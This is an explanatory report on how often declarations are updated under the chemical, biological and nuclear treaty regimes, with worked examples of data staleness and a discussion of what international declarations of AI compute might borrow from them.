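# How often treaty declarations are updated: the chemical, biological and nuclear schedules, and what they imply for AI data centers

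## What a declaration update is, and why its timing matters

Arms-control treaties often require governments to report on facilities, materials and activities that could serve a banned weapons program. A declaration is a state's formal report of this information to a treaty body or to the other parties. A state makes its first declaration when it joins a treaty, then has to send updates because factories open and close and goods cross borders. Depending on the information, negotiators have required updates once a year, every three months, or whenever a particular event occurs.

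Most experience with these choices comes from the regimes for chemical, biological and nuclear technology. Proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence borrow freely from them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), for instance, compares a registry of AI chips to the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium and plutonium, but warns that these inspectors work only with the consent of the states they inspect.

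### The three regimes

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires its parties to destroy any they have. Many of the chemicals also have ordinary industrial uses. Under Article VI, companies may keep making them for peaceful purposes, but governments must declare the plants and open them to inspection. The convention sorts the chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with the tightest rules for Schedule 1. Governments send their declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has its own inspectors. Each state is legally required to make an initial declaration soon after it joins, and further declarations every year.

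The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons, but it has no verification regime. Instead, as Shearer, Potter and colleagues describe in *Increasing BWC Assurance through Transparency & Information Sharing*, the parties adopted confidence-building measures (CBMs), a set of forms for states to fill in once a year. According to *Confidence Building Measures*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the exchange began in 1987, and today's forms cover laboratories and biodefense programs, disease outbreaks, publication of research, legislation, past weapons programs and vaccine plants. States send the completed set, called a CBM return, to the BWC Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, but they have no legal duty to do so. The conference that created the forms spoke of "politically binding measures",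 and according to *BWC Confidence Building Measures*, the parties still disagree over whether this phrase obliges or only encourages them to take part. A working group is trying to strengthen the convention and had a December 2026 deadline. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reported that the group's August session ended with a brief procedural report and a draft still under revision.

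The nuclear regime has more layers. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and each concludes a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use. This arrangement was weak at detecting what states had not declared. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says in *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* that the 1991 discovery of a secret weapons program in Iraq led member states to conclude that the agency needed better means of finding undeclared activities. The IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that brings one into force also declares its fuel-cycle research, the activities on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, and its manufacture and export of specialized equipment.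 Inspectors may then visit at short notice to check that the declarations are correct and complete. A state can decline the Protocol, but it is legally binding once in force. At the end of 2024, 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement and a Protocol in force, and 47 had only the agreement, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

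### Why a first declaration goes stale

Two kinds of figure appear in declarations, and they age differently. A stock is what exists at a date: plants standing, tonnes in storage, chips installed. A flow is what moves or is made during a period: tonnes produced in a year, machines exported in a quarter. They are connected by simple bookkeeping:

stock today = stock at the last declaration + what has arrived since − what has left since

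A declared stock becomes less accurate with every unreported arrival or departure, and this happens faster in a busier sector. A declared flow stays accurate. If a plant made eight tonnes last year, that figure will always be correct, but over time it becomes a poorer guide to what the plant is doing now.

A treaty body can also keep its count of a stock current without a new inventory, provided it gets good reports of what is added and removed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of eight proposed AI agreements, treats existing and new chips separately. Most existing chips would come under control through declarations when a state joins, while new chips would need tracking from the factory onward. Without that tracking, the first inventory would cover a shrinking share of all chips.

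How much an out-of-date declaration matters depends on its use, and it matters most for inspections. The OPCW can send routine inspectors to a Schedule 2 site only if a plant there has handled more than a set amount in one of the past three years or expects to in the next. UK government guidance, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), puts the declaration threshold at one-tenth of the inspection threshold. The frequency of later visits depends partly on the plant's capacity, the quantities it stores and how easily its operators could convert it. If those figures are old, inspectors are planning visits using information that may no longer describe the plant.

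When one source is checked against another, it matters more that the figures cover the same period than that they are recent. When a chemical crosses a border, both the exporting and the importing state may have to declare it, and OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) has an annex on what to do when the two figures disagree. An exporter's quarterly figure is of little use against an importer's yearly total until the year is over and someone can add up the quarters. When the OPCW's staff have a question about a state's own declaration, the OPCW's governing council urges the state to send a first reply within 90 days, so an error can remain well past the filing deadline.

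Updates can also reassure other governments, which is the stated purpose of the BWC returns. UNODA says the returns aim to prevent or reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Every party can read every return, though nobody at the BWC has the formal job of compiling or analyzing them. For reassurance, regularity probably matters as much as freshness, because a government that has received its neighbor's return every spring for twenty years will notice if one doesn't arrive.

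### How old the information is

The reporting period is the time that one declaration covers, usually a calendar year or a quarter. The filing lag is the time between the end of that period and the deadline. For example, the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* gives 15 April 2024 as the deadline for a return for 2023, so the reporting period was one year and the filing lag was about three and a half months.

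Call the reporting period *T* and the filing lag *L*, and suppose that each declaration describes how things stood when its period ended. On the day a state files, using all the time it has, the information is already *L* old. It then grows older by a day each day until the next declaration replaces it. That one describes a date *T* later and arrives *T* later. Just before it arrives, the old information has reached an age of *L* + *T*. For a state that files on the deadline, then:

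age just after filing = *L*

age just before the next filing = *L* + *T*

The average age over the whole cycle is *L* + *T*/2. The time that a single event stays unreported falls between the same two limits. It is *L* for an event on the last day of the period and *L* + *T* for an event on the first day.

In a yearly system, most of the staleness comes from the interval between reports (*T*) rather than the lag allowed by the deadline (*L*). With yearly reports and a 90-day lag, the declared information is between 90 and 455 days old. Cutting the lag to 30 days reduces the maximum age only to 395 days, while keeping the 90-day lag and reporting every quarter reduces it to about 181. These figures assume that declarations arrive on time. If the next one is *d* days late, the maximum age becomes *L* + *T* + *d*, and if it never arrives, there is no maximum.

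An imaginary chemical plant makes a chemical from part B of Schedule 2, for which the OPCW's text sets the declaration threshold at 1 tonne a year and the inspection threshold at 10 tonnes. At the end of 2025, its equipment could make 40 tonnes a year (a stock figure, since it describes the plant as it stands). During 2025 it made 8 tonnes (a flow), and it made no more than that in the years before. The government declares both numbers on 31 March 2026, the last day allowed, when they are 90 days old.

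In May the operator installs a second reactor and doubles the plant's capacity. By December the plant has made 30 tonnes, three times the threshold for routine inspection. On 30 March 2027, the latest report of past activity still describes a plant with a capacity of 40 tonnes that made 8 tonnes, and that information is 454 days old. A new declaration arrives the next day. The information is then 90 days old, and the record of past production shows for the first time that the plant is subject to routine inspection.

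A real plant of this kind should not stay out of view for so long, because the CWC requires governments to file a forecast before each year begins, in addition to the backward-looking report. They must also declare any activity planned after the forecast shortly before it starts. That last notice is an event-driven update, which is due when something has happened or is about to happen rather than on a fixed date. The CWC has another for riot control agents such as tear gas, where a state must update its list within 30 days of a change. The delay for these notices does not include *T*. It is only the time the rule allows after the event, or zero if the notice must come first. The drawback is that when a state sends nothing, it is hard to tell whether it had nothing to report or kept quiet.

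### What a declaration of AI compute would contain

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. It comes from thousands of specialized chips in data centers that draw many megawatts of electricity, and this physical scale makes it a candidate for declarations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, argues that compute is easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and lists the number of chips in use, their energy consumption and their location among the things outsiders could verify. A compute declaration would therefore list sites, the IT power at each (the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, in megawatts), and the chips installed there. Because chips differ in speed, their combined capacity is usually expressed in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance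 of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision common in AI work.

The most detailed model is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their register would give the location, type, quantity, serial numbers and interconnections of the chips in every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Under a simpler design, states would list every data center above a certain size, such as 5 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues against this because the list would include sensitive government facilities and many buildings without AI chips. It cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center power went to work other than AI. Under either design, installed chips are a stock and deliveries of new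 chips are a flow, and the bookkeeping is the same as for chemicals.

Even a first declaration would add a good deal to what is publicly known. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total.

As of December 2026, no treaty requires any state to declare its compute. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for an agreement like theirs does not yet exist. Broader diplomacy is also at an early stage. On 23 November 2026, the UN Secretary-General asked member states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

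If negotiators include declarations of compute in an AI agreement, they could choose from or combine four schedules used in the older regimes. The CWC requires a yearly report and a yearly forecast. The BWC has a yearly return that is light and legally voluntary. The Additional Protocol has yearly updates and quarterly reports on exports. The fourth schedule is a notice triggered by a specific event, which the CWC and the Additional Protocol both use in addition to their regular reports.

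## A yearly report and a yearly forecast: the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the CWC, each government reports every spring what its chemical plants did during the previous calendar year, and forecasts every autumn what the more sensitive plants will do in the next one. The OPCW calls the report an annual declaration on past activities (ADPA) and the forecast an annual declaration on anticipated activities (ADAA). The rules for both are in Parts VI to IX of the Verification Annex, a technical appendix with the same legal force as the treaty's main articles.

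### Which plants a government must declare

Part VI covers Schedule 1, which includes nerve and blister agents with very few peaceful uses. Part VII covers Schedule 2, which lists chemicals that could serve as weapons or as ingredients for them but that industry also uses on a modest scale. One of them, PFIB, is a toxic by-product of fluoropolymer manufacture that plants usually destroy on site. Part VIII covers Schedule 3, which lists chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as the triethanolamine in toiletries and detergents. Part IX goes beyond the schedules to cover "discrete organic chemicals", a category that includes most carbon compounds. The treaty calls the sites that make them "other chemical production facilities".

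The schedules organize verification and do not define chemical weapons. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The ban still applies to a plant below every threshold, but its government doesn't have to declare the plant.

| Group | Activity that makes a site declarable | Report on the past year | Forecast |
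|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Making any amount for protection against chemical weapons, or more than 100 grams a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Within 90 days of year end | 90 days before the year begins |
| Schedule 2 | Making, processing or consuming more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year in one plant, depending on the chemical | Within 90 days of year end | 60 days before the year begins |
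| Schedule 3 | Making more than 30 tonnes of one chemical a year in one plant | Within 90 days of year end | 60 days before the year begins |
| Other organic chemicals | Making more than 200 tonnes a year in total, or more than 30 tonnes in one plant of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Within 90 days of year end | None |

Schedule 2 has three thresholds because its chemicals differ in danger: 1 kg for chemicals marked with an asterisk in part A, 100 kg for the rest of part A, and 1 tonne for part B. It also has a longer look-back period than the other schedules. Under the treaty text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification Part VII*, a Schedule 2 site must be declared if it passed the threshold in any of the last three calendar years or is expected to in the next one, so one year above the threshold keeps a site declarable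 for three more. For Schedule 3, only the last year and the next one count, and for the other organic chemicals only the last.

The spring deadline is 31 March, or 30 March in a leap year. Schedule 1 forecasts for 2026 were due on 2 October 2025, according to OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025). The deadline for Schedule 2 and 3 forecasts is 1 November (OPCW, 2025).

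### What goes on the forms

For a Schedule 2 site, the government first declares stock information, meaning facts about the site at a point in time. It gives the site's name, owner and address, and the location and main activities of each plant there. It also states whether each plant's equipment is dedicated to the declared chemical or has other uses, and how much of the chemical the plant could make in a year.

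The government lists the tonnages on a separate sheet for each chemical. In the spring version, it enters how much the site made, processed, consumed, imported and exported during the year, and for what purpose. (Processing a chemical means purifying it or mixing it with something else, and consuming it means turning it into another chemical.) In the autumn version, it enters how much the site expects to make, process and consume, and when. Under OPCW guidance, these dates should be accurate to within three months if possible.

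Both the yearly report and the yearly forecast include the description, so the OPCW receives a new capacity figure twice a year but a figure for past output only once. The longest gap between descriptions is 215 days, from 31 March to 1 November.

Declarations for the other groups follow the same structure, with more or less detail. For Schedule 1, governments list the quantity of each chemical, the ingredients used to make it and every transfer to or from another country. For Schedule 3, they report one of five broad bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, instead of an exact tonnage. For the other organic chemicals, they give only a band for the site's total output, an approximate number of plants and codes for the type of product.

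### National totals

Alongside the site declarations, each government submits aggregate national data, which are the country's totals for the past year. These cover production, processing, consumption, imports and exports for each Schedule 2 chemical, and production, imports and exports for each Schedule 3 chemical. The government breaks the trade figures down by partner country. The data include no company names or forecasts.

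The national totals include activity that the site declarations leave out. Suppose twenty workshops each consume 200 kg of a part B chemical in a year. None reaches the 1 tonne threshold, so none has to be declared as a site, but the government must include their combined 4 tonnes in its national data. A site that only imports or exports a Schedule 2 chemical doesn't need to be declared either, but its shipments count toward the totals. In the UK, which applies no minimum quantity, 253 organizations contributed national data in 2025 and only nine made Schedule 2 site declarations, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

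OPCW staff then match each country's declared exports with its partners' declared imports. A difference counts as a discrepancy if it exceeds 1 tonne for a part B chemical or 30 tonnes for a Schedule 3 chemical. OPCW describes these mismatches as a major and long-standing problem. Some occur because a shipment leaves port in December and arrives in January, so the two governments enter it under different years. Others come from clerical errors, confusion over units, and customs officers or traders who don't know the rules. Because there are so many innocent explanations, a single mismatch is weak evidence of anything. Having two governments report on the same shipment is still valuable, because nearly everything else in the system comes from one government alone.

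### One plant through a full cycle

The imaginary part B plant from the previous section shows how the filings work together. In October 2025, the ministry asks the operator about its plans for 2026. The operator has not yet ordered a second reactor and expects to make 9 tonnes between February and April. The government sends that forecast to The Hague on 1 November, and on 31 March 2026 it reports the 8 tonnes made in 2025. In May the second reactor arrives, doubling the plant's capacity, and the operator runs both until December. The government should have declared the extra production at least five days before it began, but the operator never told the ministry.

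| Filing date | What the government files | Output for the year | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2025 | Forecast for 2026 | 9 tonnes | 40 tonnes a year |
| 31 March 2026 | Report on 2025 | 8 tonnes | 40 tonnes a year |
| 1 November 2026 | Forecast for 2027 | 35 tonnes | 80 tonnes a year |
| 31 March 2027 | Report on 2026 | 30 tonnes | 80 tonnes a year |

The change first appears on 1 November 2026, when the new forecast lists the plant's capacity as 80 tonnes. Five months later, the report on 2026 lists an output of 30 tonnes against a forecast of 9. OPCW staff can then ask why they received no notice of the extra 21 tonnes. They could realistically find out this way, since OPCW notes that governments often declare added plans late, and that in many cases its staff identify the added activity only from the report on past activities or during an inspection.

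A jump from 8 tonnes to 30 would have stood out even without a forecast, since the OPCW could have compared one year's report with the next. The forecast also lets the OPCW tell planned growth from unplanned growth. If the operator had forecast 30 tonnes in November 2025, the same jump would have been unremarkable, and the site would have been open to inspection from the start of 2026.

Suppose the operator wants to hide the expansion. It tells the ministry that it made 9 tonnes in 2026, as forecast, and doesn't mention the second reactor. Comparing the report with the forecast reveals no discrepancy, because both numbers came from the same company through the same ministry. The national data might still reveal the extra production. If the operator sold 15 tonnes to a customer abroad and that customer's country declared the import, the OPCW would see that the operator's country had exported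 more of the chemical than it claimed to have made. If the chemical never crossed a border, finding the extra production would take an inspection.

### From declaration to inspection

The declarations largely determine where inspectors go. For Schedule 2, a forecast above the inspection threshold makes a site subject to routine inspections, even if the plant has never made that much. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells companies above the threshold, in its *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, to expect a first inspection within a year of their initial declaration. The OPCW then decides how often to return based on risk, up to twice a year, and keeps the timing unpredictable.

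Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 site and may stay for 96 hours. They can see the records they need to check independently that production matches the declarations, and can take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals. A site would find it hard to hide a second reactor from them.

Schedule 3 sites face a lighter system, set out in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification Part VIII*. Only sites that make more than 200 tonnes are open to inspection. The OPCW chooses among them at random, with weights for geographical balance and for what it knows about each site, including the chemical and the activities there. Inspectors stay for no more than 24 hours, and see records only if the government agrees that this would help. A cap also limits how many inspections one country can receive each year at its Schedule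 3 sites and other organic chemical sites combined. If a country declares *N* such sites, the limit is:

3 + 0.05 × *N*, or 20, whichever is lower

The UK's 2025 declarations for these two groups came from 66 organizations, all makers of other organic chemicals. If each has one site, the formula gives 6.3, so the UK could receive at most six inspections. It received three that year and six the year before. A country reaches the ceiling of 20 inspections at 340 sites. In a country with 1,000 sites, inspectors could visit at most 2% of them in a year.

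With so few inspections available, it is wasteful to send a team to a plant that has closed. This used to happen quite often with the other organic chemicals, which governments declare in a list that they update every spring. Some ministries thought they could remove a site by leaving it out of the update, but the OPCW read the omission as "no change" and kept the site on the list. Inspectors then arrived to find nothing declarable. In 2008 the OPCW recommended that governments send a complete new list each year. It reports that declarations for an average of 99% of these sites are now replaced in full every year, and that wasted visits have fallen. The deadline stayed the same, and the improvement came from asking governments to restate everything instead of sending only the changes.

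### The case for one cycle a year

Parts VII and VIII of the annex set the yearly cycle but give no reason for it, so the argument for it has to be based on how chemical companies and ministries work.

Chemical plants are expensive and long-lived, and the number a country must declare changes slowly. Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero has counts from 1997, the year the CWC took effect. Nine organizations made Schedule 2 site declarations that year, and nine did in 2025. The count rose to 19 in between but never changed by more than three from one year to the next. For the other organic chemicals, the count fell from 132 to 66 over the same period, and its largest one-year change after 1998 was a drop of 14. These are net figures, so they would not show one company leaving as another joined, and they don't measure each plant's output. Even so, a quarterly list of British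 sites would mostly have repeated the previous one.

The work needed for each filing is another reason to report yearly. The British authority contacts about 350 organizations every year to collect the figures, then checks them, adds up the national totals and sends everything to The Hague. In 2025 it filed its report on the past year on 18 March, its Schedule 1 forecast on 20 August and its forecast for the other two schedules on 23 September. Quarterly reports would mean collecting those figures four times a year, from many companies that handle only small amounts. Chemical companies presumably total their production at the end of the year anyway, so reporting a yearly figure takes them little extra work.

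The forecast is the best argument for the design. With the yearly report alone, the OPCW's information can be 455 days old. The forecasts also give it a predicted figure for the current year throughout that year. It can use this figure to plan inspections when a report is late, as it was for nearly a quarter of the states that declared activities for 2023. The forecast also brings new plants into the system before they start. If an operator plans to make 5 tonnes of a part B chemical next year, its plant must be declared by 1 November, even if it has never made any. A report on past activities might not include that plant until 15 months after it opened.

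Requiring a forecast as well as a report may also deter diversion. A company that intends to divert chemicals has to decide what to forecast before the year begins, then keep its later report consistent with both that forecast and its production records. Each additional filing is another chance to make a mistake. The deterrent effect is hard to measure, but the forecast adds little work.

### What a forecast misses, and who checks it

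Forecasts are least reliable where production follows research needs. The OPCW says Schedule 1 facilities have difficulty predicting which chemicals a laboratory will need during the year and in what quantities. Schedule 1 chemicals are under the tightest controls but have the weakest rule for updating forecasts, because the treaty doesn't require governments to amend a forecast when a laboratory adds to its production plans. Some governments do so anyway, but many don't. Inspectors have therefore found chemicals that were missing from the forecast and not yet due to be reported, and recorded them as "undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals".

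For Schedules 2 and 3, a government must declare an increase in quantity over the forecast but not a shortfall, so an operator can avoid paperwork by forecasting high. The inspection threshold limits this for Schedule 2, because a part B plant that forecasts 12 tonnes becomes open to inspection even if it makes only 8. A high forecast has no such effect when the quantities are well below or well above the threshold. The Schedule 3 bands hide even larger differences. A plant that forecasts 1,100 tonnes and makes 9,900 stays within one band, so its forecast and its yearly report carry the same code.

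Filing early also means relying on older plans. When the UK sent its forecast on 23 September 2025, the year it described was still 100 days away, and companies were estimating production up to 15 months ahead. A ministry that waits until the deadline can use newer plans but risks missing it. There is no forecast for the other organic chemicals, which account for most of Britain's declared sites, so those figures can become as old as the yearly report allows.

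Nobody can verify a forecast when it arrives, because the activity hasn't happened yet. Inspectors can check part of it during the year. Otherwise, it can only be compared with the report on the same year, which for the imaginary plant came 515 days after the forecast. Only the OPCW's staff are well placed to make that comparison. Other governments can ask for the list of declared Schedule 2 and 3 sites, with their locations, main activities and chemicals, but the treaty doesn't entitle them to the tonnages or, for Schedule 2, the capacities. The staff also depend on governments to answer their questions. If an error or omission prevents the staff from telling whether a site is open to inspection, they send a reminder after 60 days and inform the OPCW's governing council if they have no answer after 90.

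Neither the yearly report nor the yearly forecast covers a plant that its government doesn't know about. OPCW says that ministries sometimes identify a Schedule 2 or 3 site only after it has been running for several years, and then often declare only the latest year. Inspectors have sometimes discovered on their first visit that earlier declarations were missing. Quarterly deadlines would not have revealed these plants sooner, because nobody was filing declarations for them.

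## A light yearly return without inspections: the Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC's yearly return resembles the CWC's report on past activities. A government reports on the previous calendar year by 15 April, instead of 31 March under the CWC. If it files on the deadline, the information is between 105 and 470 days old, 15 days older than under the CWC. But under the BWC, no inspector uses the return to plan a visit, and no official checks it.

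### How the forms came about

The BWC's parties hold a review conference roughly every five years, and the second one, in September 1986, created the exchange. The conference chose four subjects: high-security laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks, the publication of research, and contacts between scientists. Experts from 39 states worked out the details in Geneva the following spring, including the yearly cycle and the April deadline, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022). The first returns were due on 15 October 1987, about a year after the conference. Negotiators could move this quickly because the measures are not part of the treaty, so no parliament had to ratify them.

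The 1991 review conference added biodefense programs, legislation, past weapons programs and vaccine plants to the declarations. It also added a cover sheet with boxes for "nothing to declare" and "nothing new to declare". For the next 15 years, UN staff printed the returns as they arrived, typically in a volume of more than 1,000 pages in a mixture of six languages. They had no explicit authority to remind governments that hadn't filed. The 2006 conference made the new Implementation Support Unit responsible for handling the returns and sending a reminder three months before the deadline. It also told each state to name a contact official. The parties last changed the forms in 2011, when they dropped Form D, on scientific contacts, and made small revisions to the others.

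The unit introduced an electronic platform for the returns in 2018 and rebuilt it in March 2024. It holds more than 2,300 returns going back to 1987, which users can search and machine-translate. Most governments still email a PDF. According to a United Nations (2025) transcript, the unit's chief told the BWC's working group that by mid-August 2025, only 30 of that year's 102 returns had come in through the platform.

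### What the six forms ask for

| Form | What the government reports | How quickly the content is likely to change |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with very high safety standards, or that specialize in work directly related to the convention | Slowly, since such laboratories take years to plan and build |
| A, part 2 | Biodefense research programs | From year to year, as projects start and end |
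| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease, and similar events caused by toxins | Within days |
| C | How the country encourages scientists to publish and use their research | Slowly for policies, yearly for lists of publications |
| E | Laws, regulations and other measures | Slowly |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programs | Hardly ever, unless a government reveals more of its history |
| G | Vaccine production plants | Slowly |

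Nobody appears to have measured these rates, but they fit how governments prepare their returns. *BWC Confidence Building Measures* draws on interviews with 53 experts, 38 of them from national delegations. Several delegations said they write each year's return by editing the previous one, which would save little effort if most of the content were new.

A yearly cycle is therefore frequent enough for most of the forms, and more than frequent enough for E and F. The bigger problem is whether the forms still cover the right activities. Some of the interviewees pointed out that scientists can do high-consequence research in laboratories below the top level of containment, which Form A may not capture, and that work that once needed large-scale production now needs much less space. A government could keep its list of top-containment laboratories up to date while the relevant research moved to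 laboratories that aren't on it.

### What the returns leave out

A BWC return contains no forecast. If a country opens a high-containment laboratory in January 2026, the first return to cover it is due in April 2027, even if the government had planned the building for years. The return also has no quarterly part, and its forms don't require trade figures, so nobody can use them to match exports against imports as the OPCW does.

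The Implementation Support Unit only counts the returns and publishes the totals, and even this is awkward because governments fill in the cover sheet differently. The rules for new members are also unclear. In August 2025 Germany asked whether a new member's first return should cover the year it joined or the year before, and the unit's chief had no precise answer.

The BWC Implementation Support Unit advises officials to meet the yearly deadline whenever possible, but it accepts returns at any time and tells officials that a late return is much better than none.

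Each government also decides whether the public may see its return. In 2025, about 65% restricted theirs to other BWC parties, so independent researchers cannot examine most of them. Other governments can, but few of the officials who prepare returns seem to do so regularly. When the unit surveyed about 60 of these officials at a workshop in late 2024, 7% said they regularly looked at other countries' returns, 34% said they sometimes did, and 59% said they hardly ever or never did. The sample was small and may not be representative, and intelligence analysts may be reading the returns instead. But the exchange is meant to reassure governments, and it can't do much to reassure those that don't read the returns. In the same survey, 77% saw value in some kind of collective discussion of the returns.

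### Form B: an alarm that became an archive

Form B covers disease outbreaks, the one subject that changes within days, and its designers wanted early warning. Under the 1986 text, governments were to share basic data on an unusual outbreak, if possible, "as soon as it is available". In 1991 the parties removed "if possible". Wheelis (1999), in *Outbreaks of Disease*, explains that governments were meant to send an initial report immediately after recognizing an outbreak, then a follow-up in their next yearly return. On paper, the form combines an event-driven update with a periodic one.

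Wheelis found compliance "variable and generally poor", with many states providing incomplete information or none. One cause was weak disease surveillance, which no reporting rule can fix. Another was poor contact between the health and agriculture ministries, which investigate outbreaks, and the foreign ministries, which handle BWC reporting.

The World Health Organization's rules at the time avoided this problem. They required notice within 24 hours of a country's first case of cholera, plague or yellow fever, and the health ministry could send it directly. They also required less judgment, because an official only had to recognize a disease on a short list. Form B instead asks governments to report outbreaks that "seem to deviate from the normal pattern", and the 1991 conference conceded that no universal standard existed for what counts as a deviation. A government that prefers to wait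 can therefore always decide that an outbreak isn't unusual enough yet.

The unit's instructions now give a single deadline for all six forms. A government that waits for the deadline would report an outbreak from early January 2025 in April 2026, more than 15 months later. By then, other governments will have read about it on disease-monitoring sites such as ProMED. Form B still has some value as an official explanation of an event that might otherwise look suspicious, but a yearly record comes too late to give prompt notice.

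### The case for asking little

The best argument for the light return is that, for most of its history, the realistic alternative was no return at all. Negotiations on a binding protocol to strengthen the BWC began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001, and the parties didn't put verification back on their agenda until 2022. The yearly exchange continued throughout, even though governments could not agree on binding obligations.

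Many of the experts interviewed for *BWC Confidence Building Measures* said that the first return takes far more effort than later ones, because officials have to find out which laboratories and programs count and who can describe them. After that, they can update the existing return and list of contacts. If the first return is the main obstacle, it makes sense to keep it small. The number of parties that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, a sign that modest demands and practical help get more states to file.

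Compiling a return benefits the government itself, even if no one else reads it. Ministries that rarely talk to each other about biological weapons have to share what they know, as CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) describes, and the government can check that it knows about all the relevant work in its own country.

However, even this light return can take weeks to prepare. In the workshop survey, a fifth of the officials spent about two weeks on their country's return and a third spent longer. Many were new to the job (42% had done it for only one or two years), so a country can lose the habit of filing when an official leaves. Some officials have no legal power to demand information from other ministries. Bhutan told the working group in 2025 that the main obstacle was a lack of resources, not of political will, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building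 and transparency plus taking stock* (2025).

Much of the recent growth also depends on outside help. The unit has run 55 training events since 2022, funded largely by voluntary donations, and its chief warned that the progress could reverse if the money stopped. Any addition to the forms would again increase the work of preparing a return. Delegates in 2025 recognized that more detail makes a return more useful but probably reduces the number of returns.

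### Why a return cannot show compliance

The unit's chief was blunt about the limits of the system in August 2025. The returns are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", he said, and the parties never designed them for assessing compliance. (Diplomats at the BWC tend to reserve "declaration" for reports under a verification system, which is narrower than the usual sense.)

A return contains what one government chooses to share. The experts interviewed for *BWC Confidence Building Measures* thought states were unlikely to include anything incriminating or anything not already available elsewhere. Many also worried about missing or inaccurate information. Some of these gaps and errors are innocent, because countries differ over what counts as biodefense, translators render key terms differently, and small offices make mistakes. The BWC has no process for questioning a return,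 so other governments have little way of telling a mistake from a lie. The OPCW's staff, by contrast, can write back with questions and send inspectors to many of the declared sites.

Defenders of the returns can accept all this and still see a use for them, because a false return puts a government on record. If other evidence later contradicts the return, the government has a discrepancy to explain. But that evidence has to come from another source, and someone has to compare it with the return.

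The parties disagree about what should follow. In 2025 Switzerland suggested considering whether some of the forms should become legally binding declarations within a future verification system, and Panama said they could help direct on-site inspections. Russia and Iran supported the returns but insisted they could not replace binding verification. Some delegations would rather work on verification than improve the forms. They have a point if a better voluntary return would let governments put off the harder negotiation over verification. But nobody knows when that negotiation would succeed, and until it does, the returns are the convention's only formal transparency tool.

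### Filing one form at a time

The working group's main proposal for first-time filers is to let them start with part of a return. In 2012 and 2013 the parties agreed to consider this "step-by-step" approach and said that an imperfect first return should have no negative consequences. Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, Malaysia, the Republic of Korea and Switzerland developed the idea in *Step-by-Step Approach to CBM Participation* (2017), arguing that one form is better than none. In their first example, a government files Form E on legislation in year one, adds A and F in year two, and completes the set with B, C and G in year three, updating the earlier forms each time.

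This order helps the officials doing the work, because they can build contacts across ministries before they ask for sensitive data. It is less useful to readers, because laws change slowly and are often already public, while information on laboratories and biodefense programs comes a year later and information on outbreaks comes last. Another of the seven states' examples starts with outbreaks and vaccine plants, which involves the health ministry first and gives other governments more current information from the start. The paper leaves the choice to each state.

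The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its chair circulated that October, encourages states that have difficulty with the forms to file step by step "as an interim measure". They should move to complete returns "as soon as feasible", but the draft sets no date, so a state could stay at the first step indefinitely. Under the draft, the unit would also run a training program and a network of volunteer experts, and would compile factual information from the returns so that states could look for trends. The parties would review the forms every five years. None of these proposals changes the yearly schedule, adds a forecast or gives the unit authority to question a return.

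When the group returned to the subject in 2026, it disagreed over future changes to the forms. In February, delegates could not agree on whether the report should list past proposals, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). One change Russia wants is for states to report military biological work they carry out in other countries. Some of the experts interviewed for *BWC Confidence Building Measures* considered this politically motivated and feared it would cast suspicion on legitimate cooperation. In August, Russia pressed for the report to say that states should consider proposals already made, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

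A facilitator from Peru offered a compromise on 21 August, the last day of the session. Iran, the United States and Australia asked for more time, Australia because its small delegation had been unable to follow all the parallel talks. Australia withdrew its objection that afternoon, according to a United Nations transcript, and the group approved the paragraph. The group had then provisionally agreed on the whole section about confidence-building.

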